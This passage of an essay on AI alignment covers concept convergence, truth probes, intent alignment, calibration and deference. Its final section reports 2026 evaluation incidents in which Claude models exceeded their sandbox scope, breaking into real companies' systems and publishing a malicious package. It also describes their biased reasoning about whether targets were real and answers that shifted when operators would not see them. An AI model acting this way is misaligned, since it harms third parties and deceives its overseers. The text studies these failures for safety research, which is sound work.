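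The fourth step is right about strange cases, but a reporter doesn't have to resolve them. If someone grinds the diamond to dust, the reporter can answer "unclear", and a planner can stick to plans that leave the diamond clearly intact. This isn't a complete solution, because a person who had never heard of mirrored molecules would have no reason to teach the system that the dog's case was unclear.

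On the fifth step, factual labels do carry some information about values. When people label a diamond as "still there" after it has rolled over, the system can learn that they don't care which way up the diamond is.

These objections still allow a weaker conclusion. If two concepts fit all the labels but give different answers in a new case, no method can guarantee a correct answer from the labels alone. As in the argument from complexity, the danger depends on inductive bias, in this case on whether learners tend to learn the concepts people use.

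### Whether different learners find the same concepts

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the researcher John Wentworth, predicts that different learners will often form similar concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but predicting its effect on the rest of the room requires little more than its temperature and pressure, because most of the molecular detail cancels out. If much of the world can be summarised like this, any efficient learner should arrive at roughly the same summaries. Developers would still have to locate a concept such as "diamond" inside a network, but they could expect it to be there.

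In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of such convergence. As vision and language models get larger, their measures of how similar different items are become more alike. The vision models learn from pictures and the language models from text, so Huh and colleagues suggest that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) checked how much of this agreement was due to chance. Larger networks can seem more alike simply because they represent each item with more numbers, which inflates some measures of similarity. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a larger network has more chances to score high. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged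 to their pictures, then recalculated the scores, including the search for the best layers. They counted similarity as real only if it exceeded the level in the shuffled data.

The correction was applied to 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model. A common measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction, and at 0.45 after it. Another measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, which would be about 1% by chance. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore seem to match more closely in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

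Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend, so convergence of the whole representation remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a measure of overall similarity). It concludes that much of the resemblance comes from the models' shared design, and that trained models agree more about their inputs than about how to reason from them. Both scores may be partly due to chance, since Gröger and colleagues found this measure to be inflated.

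*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models' representations converge as overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what they are converging to. The question for ontology identification is whether they converge on human concepts, and comparing nearest neighbours is a weak test of that. In a representation based on appearance, a convincing fake diamond would be one of a real diamond's nearest neighbours. Two models could have the same nearest neighbours for every object even if only one of them classified the fake as a diamond.

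*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures don't show that two systems represent the same thing. It recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task. There is also little evidence about networks that predict the effects of actions, as the vault's predictor does. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such networks as largely unexplored.

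### A judge described in quantum fields

A thought experiment, also from an internet forum, involves a predictor whose concepts are as different from ours as possible. It has unlimited computing power and predicts the world using quantum field theory, the physics of elementary particles. It represents the state of the fields at every point in space, but has nothing that stands directly for a person. The developers want it to do what a wise human judge would approve of, so they reward it whenever its outputs match the judge's verdicts.

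During training, many different patterns in the fields match those verdicts. One corresponds to the judge's opinion, but others correspond to the sound waves in front of his mouth or to the computer memory that stores his answers. After the judge goes home, the air in the room still moves and the memory still contains something. A system that had learned to track either one would keep tracking it, even though neither would still be connected to the judge's opinion.

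A predictor this powerful could simulate the judge and find out what he would say about anything, but training may not have made it act on the answer. Training rewarded any pattern that matched the judge's verdicts, and simulating him is only one such pattern.

Another reply is that this is an ordinary failure to generalise, so it should become less likely as AI systems get better at generalising. The thought experiment's defenders answer that good generalisation elsewhere is no evidence about this case. The system would predict the physical world perfectly in every test whichever pattern it had learned to track, so the tests couldn't show which one it had learned. Its failure would appear only where no judge was present to notice.

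This answer is correct about tests that leave every pattern in place, but developers can design better tests. They could put the judge in another room, erase the computer's memory and collect his verdicts on paper, then compare them with the system's outputs. A system that tracked sound waves or memory would fail. But each such test rules out only the stand-ins someone has thought of, and none can cover cases too complicated for any judge. General success is also some evidence if it comes from a preference for simple, human-like concepts, because the same preference would help here.

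No real system has the computing power to predict a room full of people with quantum field theory, and the thought experiment's defenders present it as a worst case. A system with limited computing power has to summarise, and the natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect its summaries to use concepts familiar to people. But a familiar concept can still stand in for the intended one. A language model might learn to track which answer a hurried rater would mark as correct instead of which answer is true, and these would usually be the same.

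### Whether probes for truth work on new material

Researchers can look for this kind of stand-in with the probes described earlier. They train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then test it on different material. If the probe detects a general representation of truth, it should still work.

Results from 2025 were mostly discouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks, because the patterns that separate true from false in one task are unrelated to those in another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested four families of models on statements altered in form but not in meaning, and concluded that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

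*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) added statements that are neither true nor false. Probes trained to answer only "true" or "false" often confidently gave these statements one of those labels. Probes trained with a third answer did much better. This is like the shelf with two old states and three new ones, except that here the researchers could supply the missing category.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more mixed results. It scored probes on Llama 3.3 by how often they ranked a true statement above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and those trained on one of five types of truth also worked well on the others. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and lies told under inverted expectations. A probe trained on inverted-expectation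 lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked the false statement higher.

A single probe trained on all the kinds of data worked well on each of them, so the model does seem to have some general representation of truth. But sycophantic lies were more distinct from other falsehoods in chat models than in base models, which have only learned to predict text. The training that turns a model into an assistant may therefore make it harder for a probe to recognise sycophantic lies as false.

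A probe can fail even when the model still represents the truth, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates. Its probe was trained on cases in which the true answer was always the answer the model was supposed to give, so the data couldn't separate truth from compliance. The probe failed when those two answers differed. A new probe, trained on a mixture of cases, recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations. The vault's reporter has a very similar problem, because its training cases couldn't separate the truth from what people believed.

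It is also good evidence that varied examples can repair a probe, as long as someone knows the right answers. The researchers knew them because they had set up the cases themselves, but the vault's owner needs the reporter most when the tampering is too subtle for anyone to label.

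## Whether good intentions are enough

If nobody can label the hardest cases, people may have to rely on a system that aims to help them and works out the right answer itself. The hospital's ordering system may have been such a system on the night the nurse moved eight vials to another ward. It was trying to keep patients supplied, but it ordered nothing because the database showed twelve vials.

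### What counts as meaning well

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He has since called this property *intent alignment*, for instance in a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

The definition covers a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not realise that its operator would object to one. It may build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. Learning more about the operator would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

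Suppose an operator prefers oranges, but her assistant buys apples because it thinks she likes them. We can describe its aim as buying apples or as getting her what she wants. Christiano uses the second description, which philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, so he counts the assistant as aligned. He admits that his definition of alignment is very imprecise, because it isn't clear what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and even less clear what it means for a person to want something.

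Other definitions of alignment depend on results. For example, we could call a system aligned with people only if they won't regret deploying it. The ordering system failed by that standard. *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits "misalignment", regardless of the cause?* describes a traffic-routing system that also failed by it, even though the system could have been trying to help every driver. After seven collisions on an icy road near a ski resort, it sent 5,000 vehicles in two hours along a shorter county road that got little winter maintenance. This caused a 14-mile traffic jam, and hundreds of people spent the night stranded in the snow.

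Christiano thinks a broader definition is defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the problems it leaves out seem much less urgent to him and likely to need quite different techniques. The hospital example fits his point about techniques, because a false stock count and a wrong goal need different fixes.

His view of what is urgent is more controversial. Some critics accept the division between motives and competence but think some problems of competence are urgent too. They worry, for instance, that a well-meaning system might fail to protect people's values from manipulation by other AI systems. In favor of his view, greater competence usually makes a well-meaning system more useful and an ill-meaning one more dangerous. That is a good reason to work on motives before systems become much more capable, though well-meaning systems can still make harmful mistakes.

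### The argument from good intentions

The case that good intentions don't suffice has four steps:

1. An agent chooses its actions using its representation of the world.
2. That representation can be wrong without the agent noticing.
3. An action that would be good if the representation were right can do grave harm if it is wrong.
4. So good intentions don't prevent grave harm.

The first step follows from how agents work, since the true state of the world can affect an agent's action only through what the agent observes. Earlier examples support the second step. The biased-coin learner became more confident in its mistake with every hundred tosses, and KataGo rated its ring of stones as safe until it was too late to save it.

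The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, illustrate the third step. In each, a faulty sensor showed the nose too high, so a control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was a simple program with no intentions, but its commands would have been reasonable if the readings had been right.

Good intentions don't guarantee safety, and Christiano never claimed they did. That leaves open how often a well-meaning agent would do serious harm.

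The best reply concerns the second step. An agent that wants what its operator wants also wants to avoid harming her by mistake. It may not know where its model of the world is wrong, but it can know that some part probably is. It would therefore look for signs of error, avoid drastic plans and ask when in doubt. A surgeon who cares about a patient checks which kidney to remove, however sure she feels. If AI systems behaved like this, few of their false beliefs would lead to disaster.

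### Armstrong's well-intentioned AI

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the idea of model splintering, develops this reply in a series of essays. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI* (2020), he imagines being a well-meaning but ignorant AI and works out how many familiar alignment problems it could reduce by itself.

Researchers looked for the images that a network trained to recognise dumbbells most strongly classed as dumbbells. They found arms as well as weights, presumably because most of the training pictures showed someone holding the dumbbell. The network might therefore classify a bare flexed arm as a dumbbell.

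Armstrong's AI treats the labelled pictures as examples of what people mean by "dumbbell", not as a definition. It finds two features that could distinguish dumbbells: metal with knobs on the ends, and flexed arms. A picture of a bare arm has only one of them, so the AI recognizes that it may be about to make a mistake. If it has to choose between "dumbbell" and "spaceship", it answers "dumbbell" and flags the answer as doubtful. If it can answer "don't know" or ask someone, it does that instead.

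The idea of treating labels and rewards as evidence comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. In simplified form,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how good the resulting behaviour is in the training environment, by the true reward, and β is how skilled the agent takes the designer to be. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stated reward to the possible true ones.

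*Inverse Reward Design* uses a test environment, a grid called Lavaland, in which the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She forgets about lava, and there is none in the training map. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so her stated reward is no evidence about how bad lava is.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, the direct route takes six steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes ten steps. The robot gives equal probability to −20, 0 and +20 as the true score for a square of lava.

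| True score for lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +20 | +14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives through the lava, as it would if it took the stated reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make it choose the route with the best worst case. Their robots reliably avoided lava in simple maps where they could sense each type of terrain directly. They did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to give the lava one of those labels.

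The method has two further limits. A robot that avoids everything new misses good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method's candidate rewards must also include a reasonable approximation to the true reward, which is the problem of realisability again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

Armstrong wants his AI to be less timid. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020), he imagines an agent trained to go through a maze to a red door, the only red object there. It now faces a blue door and a red window. Its training fits both "reach a door" and "reach something red", so it visits both objects. The training also fits "stay next to a door" and "stay next to something red", since each episode ended as soon as the agent arrived. If visiting both objects doesn't end the episode, the agent stays beside the one it thinks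 is more likely to be the intended goal.

Armstrong adds that the agent would give up some reward to ask what its goal is. Suppose it had time to reach only one object and was 60% sure the door was the right one. A reliable answer would raise its chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 100%, so it should be willing to give up to 40% of the reward for that answer.

Drastic options are more dangerous. In the third part of the series, an AI has watched surgeons cut out tumours and seen each operation scored by how few cancer cells remained. It could copy the surgeons, use a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid, which would get the best score. Choosing the acid because of its score would be an example of extremal Goodhart, a danger the AI knows about.

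To avoid it, the AI looks at what else went with high scores. Successful patients survived, lived for years, thanked their surgeons and paid more tax. If the AI raises the score while keeping these features roughly as they were, it can use the laser but not the acid. But it doesn't yet know which features people value. It might cause some pain because surgery usually does, or prod its patients to say thank you. Armstrong would have it ask people which features matter, start with small changes, and stop increasing any one feature when its usual correlation with the others starts to weaken. For example, freedom from pain normally goes with a good life, but not if the patient is permanently drugged.

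One commenter objected that this imaginary AI already divides up the world as people do. A real network might split the dumbbell pictures into "hand holding a handle", "knobs" and "forearm", or into hundreds of patterns of edges. Armstrong replied that his labels were illustrative, and that the AI only needs to notice that a picture is unusual. The commenter answered that noticing what people would consider unusual also requires seeing the world somewhat as they do.

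I think the objection is right about image classifiers like this one. A network could detect that something was odd and still be unable to ask a useful question, because nobody could tell it which of 400 edge patterns was the dumbbell. The objection has less force for language models in everyday matters, because they have learned many human concepts. But all of Armstrong's remedies depend on the AI first suspecting that something is wrong, which is a more basic problem for language models too.

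### Deciding whether to ask

Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the agent's picture of the situation is right and −1,000 if it is wrong. Asking someone costs 1 and reveals which, and the agent then drops a wrong plan. If p is the chance that the picture is wrong, then

value of acting = 10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

value of asking = 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p.

Asking is better whenever p is above 0.1%.

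| Choice | If p is 0.05% | If p is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +9.5 | −10.2 |
| Ask | +9.0 | +8.8 |
| Drop the plan | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the true chance of error is 2%, but the agent believes it is 0.05%. It acts because it expects to gain about 9.5. The true expected value of acting is −10.2, while that of asking is +8.8. The agent wants the right outcome and calculates correctly, but it does 19 worse on average than if it had asked, because one of its probabilities is wrong.

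In general, asking is worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds the inconvenience of asking divided by the harm it could prevent. The worse the possible harm, the smaller the probabilities an agent has to estimate well. Experience is a poor guide to such small probabilities. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.1%, the agent would need about 3,000 similar cases without an error, and it has no such record in a new kind of situation.

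The figure of −1,000 also comes from the agent's model of the world. If the agent believed a wrong plan was worth −5 instead, it would ask only if it put the chance of error above 20%, so it would act without asking even if it knew the true chance was 2%.

The decision therefore depends on *calibration*. An agent is calibrated if, for example, the plans it gives a 2% chance of error go wrong 2% of the time. It doesn't have to know which ones. An agent that gave every plan a 2% chance of error would ask about all of them and average 8.8 per plan, while one that could tell good plans from bad ones perfectly would average 9.8. Most of the benefit comes from getting the overall rate right, as long as people can answer that many questions.

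### Whether current models know when they are wrong

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave language models a similar decision. Each model received a series of nine offers to solve a programming problem, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the problems so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Before deciding whether to accept an offer, the model estimated its chance of success.

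The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor. Even after eight offers, every model expected to succeed more than half the time. Some models learned to compensate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon accepted only about half the offers, and its profits rose, mostly because it had become choosier rather than better at predicting which problems it would solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

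This is the most direct evidence for the worry behind the asking example, because it separates estimating a probability from deciding how to act on it. The models could make a sensible choice based on a probability, but the probability they started from was bad.

Agents are overconfident about longer tasks too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each repair was to work.

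| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

In the example, an agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure, so these averages would still be low enough to make it ask. The danger comes from predictions close to certainty, because an agent that is 100% sure of its plan has no reason to ask. Gemini 3 Pro's predictions averaged 99% when it saw only the task, before any repair existed.

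Developers can train models to be better calibrated. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for the accuracy of its stated confidence at each step of a household task. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the reward is

1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is q, the agent maximises its average reward by stating a confidence of exactly q. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to less than 12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise many of the tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

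That is progress, but even a 1-percentage-point gap would be too large in the asking example. The training reward also hardly penalises false near-certainty. An agent that says it is 99.95% sure when its true chance is 98% loses an average of (0.0195)², or about 0.0004, out of a maximum reward of 1. It loses 19 from the same mistake when it decides not to ask. A logarithmic score would penalise the mistake more heavily. Hathidara found that the choice of score made little difference in another set of tests, but those tests measured how well confidence ranked successes above failures, which is weak evidence about tiny probabilities.

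Calibration can also fail to carry over to new material. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), small open models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were correct. Moon adjusted these judgements to match the models' true accuracy, then had a separate rule withhold any answer whose probability of being correct fell below a threshold. When the adjustment was based on one set of questions and tested on another, the rule did worse at a 75% threshold than simply telling the models they could reply "I abstain".

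Distribution shift also affects an agent's estimates of its own uncertainty. The agent needs to become less confident in unfamiliar situations, but developers can check its calibration only in situations for which they have answers.

### Caution, stopping and deference

A cautious agent could drop any plan that might be disastrous. In the asking example, dropping the plan is better than acting if the chance of error is above about 1%. Below that, a cautious agent loses almost 10 for each plan it drops. Inaction can also do harm, since the hospital's patients need the antidote. An agent therefore still has to estimate how likely its plan is to go wrong before it can tell how cautious to be.

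Models can also look cautious without responding to risk. Moon told 12 small models to answer a question only if their chance of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed the rate. In a separate test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, and they still barely took the threshold into account.

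These models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in an earlier study, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by never answering.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested models on conflicting evidence from different kinds of input. When the evidence was too contradictory to support an answer, people declined to answer about 98% of the time, while no model did so more than 82% of the time. Models also declined too often when the evidence was good enough, so making them more cautious in general would fix the first problem but make them decline even more answerable questions.

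Training can make a model more selective about when it declines to answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on questions that it sometimes got right, sometimes got wrong and sometimes declined. The model then made confident errors less often, while its accuracy on questions it could answer stayed about the same. This is a developer's account of its own model, and it concerns self-contained questions with a single answer, which are much simpler than plans.

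Another idea is for an agent to stop when its results look odd. The essay *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes describing a goal in many overlapping ways and hiding some of the descriptions from the part of the agent that makes plans. If the goal is a hot cup of coffee on a desk in five minutes, the hidden checks might be that the building uses a normal amount of energy, that nobody hears a loud noise, and that the number of people in the house stays the same. A plan that passes these checks is probably sound, because the planning part couldn't aim for them, and the agent shuts down if a plan fails any of them.

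A planner that knew about the checks might look for ways around them, so the method depends on the planner not knowing about them. The checks may also block clever solutions nobody expected. The essay's reply is that this problem disappears if the checks contain only things people actually want. That seems right, but someone still has to list what people want, which is a familiar problem.

The method has a different weakness when an agent has a false picture of the world, because the agent checks its plan against its own predictions. On the night of the telephone call, the ordering system would have predicted that twelve vials were plenty, and its plan to order nothing would have passed every check. Comparing predictions with later outcomes works better, as long as some sign of trouble appears before the disaster.

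Doubts that arise during a task don't yet make good stopping signals. Kaddour and colleagues asked for new confidence estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each repair. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97% of cases, so stopping whenever it fell would have meant abandoning almost every repair. The average drop was also larger for repairs that later succeeded (46 percentage points) than for those that failed (38).

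Deference takes the decision away from the agent, for example by requiring a pharmacist to approve every order for an antidote, so the agent's estimate of its own error doesn't matter. In the asking example, a fixed rule loses only about 0.5 per plan when the chance of error is 0.05%, and gains 19 when it is 2%. Deference is therefore the best of these remedies for any kind of decision that someone has identified in advance as dangerous. For other decisions, the agent still has to recognise which plans are important enough to need approval, and it may get that wrong too.

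The reviewer also has to know something the agent doesn't. If reviewers missed half the bad plans, asking for review when there is a 2% chance of error would be worth −1.2 instead of +8.8, which is worse than dropping the plan. The pharmacist would have been an excellent reviewer because she had taken the nurse's call, but another AI model with the same records as the agent would not have helped.

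Kaddour and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared their three models' predictions before any repair existed. The models agreed on whether a repair would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs in the finished repairs, they agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of their shared predictions were correct. Looking for bugs made the models' agreement more informative, but still unreliable.

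### Whether careful belief is part of meaning well

The argument so far treats an agent's intentions and beliefs as separate. But if someone fires a gun at a friend as a joke without checking whether it is loaded, we don't say that he meant well and was misinformed. Someone who really cared about his friend would have checked. On this view, caring about evidence is part of meaning well, so a truly well-intentioned agent would not form beliefs carelessly.

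This objection narrows the argument from good intentions. If an agent put the chance of error at 2% and acted anyway to save the trouble of asking, the defect would be in what it cares about, so this would be a failure of intent alignment rather than an example of good intentions doing harm. The argument still applies to an agent that examined the evidence honestly and arrived at 0.05%. Christiano allows for this case. He says that an aligned AI would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing the importance of the choice, its own confidence and the annoyance of being asked, and that it might weigh them wrongly.

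Considering how an agent responds to evidence also makes the definition of intent alignment more precise. Critics have asked how to distinguish an agent that is wrong about what a person wants from one that is pursuing something else. If any false belief about the operator's wishes could count as an honest mistake, then even an agent that stocked only fast-moving medicines could count as trying to do what the hospital wanted. We can tell the two apart by giving the agent better information. An assistant that bought apples because it mistakenly thought its operator wanted them will switch to oranges when she corrects it. If it understands the correction and keeps buying apples, it was not trying to get her what she wanted.

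The distinction is harder to draw when an agent's goal affects its beliefs. The ordering system might arrive at 0.05% because its training rewarded finished orders and a higher figure would require it to stop and ask. The goal it had learned would then have caused its false belief. Better information might not help, since the same bias could affect how the system interpreted it.

Researchers can look for such a bias by changing what an agent stands to gain while keeping the evidence the same. Kaddour and colleagues ran a related test, asking models to judge repairs made by the same model and by others. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 23 percentage points higher for its own model's repairs, which is consistent with a bias in its own favour. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates, however, were 19 points higher for GPT's repairs than for its own. Both were overconfident about the repairs, whichever model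 made them, so favouritism can't explain most of the overconfidence, though it may have added to GPT's.

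## False belief or biased reasoning: the Claude incidents of 2026

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic then had to work out whether the models had made an honest mistake or had reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion. Each model was doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, which involves breaking into a machine on a made-up network and retrieving a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet.

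Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three of these incidents. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that supplied the exercises knew about the connection. The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag, and the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

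The models were doing what their developers had asked while mistaken about where they were, so the incidents at first seem similar to the hospital's false stock count. But the models also received many signs that their targets were real.

### What the models made of the signs

Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four separate runs, the model failed to get the flag from the fictional target, then found the real company online and attacked it. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

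Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, the model noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Its reasons included that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities for its secure connections, although they were genuine, and that the computers gave the year as 2026.

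A language model's training data end some time before people use it. A real computer in 2026 shows the year as 2026, but that date can make the computer look staged if the model's reasoning rests on the assumption that it is still 2025. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model's reasoning about the dates on security certificates followed the same pattern. A bad inference can therefore come from an out-of-date world model, without any bias towards continuing.

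The third model, an internal research model, lost its assigned target when the test environment shut the target down. The model ran experiments to test whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded it was a complete replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up the task, but a fault in the test software kept it from quitting. It then broke into a third party's machine, which it treated in its reasoning as part of the exercise.

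### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The models believed the real systems were simulated, and Anthropic called this belief arguably reasonable given the prompt. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warned that three incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

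This reading never fitted Opus 4.7 well, because the model had recognised that its target was real. Only a false belief that it had permission could excuse the model.

The evidence about the newest model was also less reassuring than it first seemed. Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. Anthropic points out that if the chances aren't independent, the model might have continued indefinitely.

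The September post identifies two faults. One is *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. The other is *recklessness*, a tendency to continue the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also withdrew its claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them only on the models' own statements. It still found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the task or tried to hide what it did.

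Experiments can separate these faults from an honest error, because each predicts a different response to a change.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Make the evidence decisive | The model changes its mind, and its behaviour follows |
| Biased reasoning | Change what the model gains by continuing, but not the evidence | What it says about the evidence changes |
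| Recklessness | Get the model to admit a greater chance of harm | It carries on as before |

A model can have more than one of these faults at once.

### The same evidence without the context

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received from its tools, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the original had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

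Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence. The gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because the fresh copies hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access. Similarly, a visitor to a film set is right to assume that a man in police uniform is an actor, even if she would take him for a policeman anywhere else.

But a reasonable starting belief should weaken as contrary evidence builds up. Suppose the prompt makes the odds 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent clue is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten clues bring the odds to about even, and twenty make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. If the model instead suspects a perfect replica of the internet, every clue is equally likely either way, so the odds should not change.

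Mythos 5's answers went in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published at about action 1,400. Neither a reasonable starting belief nor a suspected replica explains this fall.

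The test software twice replaced the transcript with a summary to save space. After the second summary, the figure jumped back to about 40%. A summary is unlikely to contain better evidence than the full transcript, so something in the transcript other than the evidence had probably been keeping the figure low. However, the first summary didn't have this effect.

The internal research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of the real internet, compared with 31% in the model's own reasoning during the investigation. Some of the evidence was misleading, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not due to chance.

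### Changing the evidence and the question

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. When it added extra signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

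That looks reckless, although "might be real" can mean anything from a slight doubt to near-certainty. When Anthropic asked directly about effects on real people or systems, the extra signs increased the rate of acknowledgement only from 10% to 17%, which could be chance. Mythos 5 may have mentioned the possibility without giving it much weight. When a line in the tool output explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

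These results fit a model that avoids harming systems it is certain are real but does little to protect systems that might be real. In the example about asking, a mistake would be so serious that checking was worthwhile even at a 0.1% chance of error.

The clearest sign of rationalisation was Mythos 5's response to a follow-up question. The model had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. The question contained no new evidence about the target, but it made the higher figure awkward. In 56% of cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of real harm, this kind of challenge led it to declare that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7% of them. A model that simply gave way under pressure would probably have stopped more often.

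Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when a question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, up from 13% without that description.

Opus 4.7 already called the company real in 89% of its answers, and a registration record showing that the business was several years old did not change what the model did. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which the model accessed the system from about 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of that 23% it only read data. A more forceful note in the user's instructions cut the share to zero.

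Opus 4.7's important false belief was therefore about permission. Correcting it changed what the model did, so by the standard applied to the assistant who buys apples, the model made a mistake rather than wanting something else. The mistake was careless, because the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, yet always conceded, when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, that its permission didn't cover a real company's system.

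Mythos 5 seems to have persisted partly because it was already on that course, and some of its persistence may not have involved reasoning about reality. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

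### When internet access was deliberate

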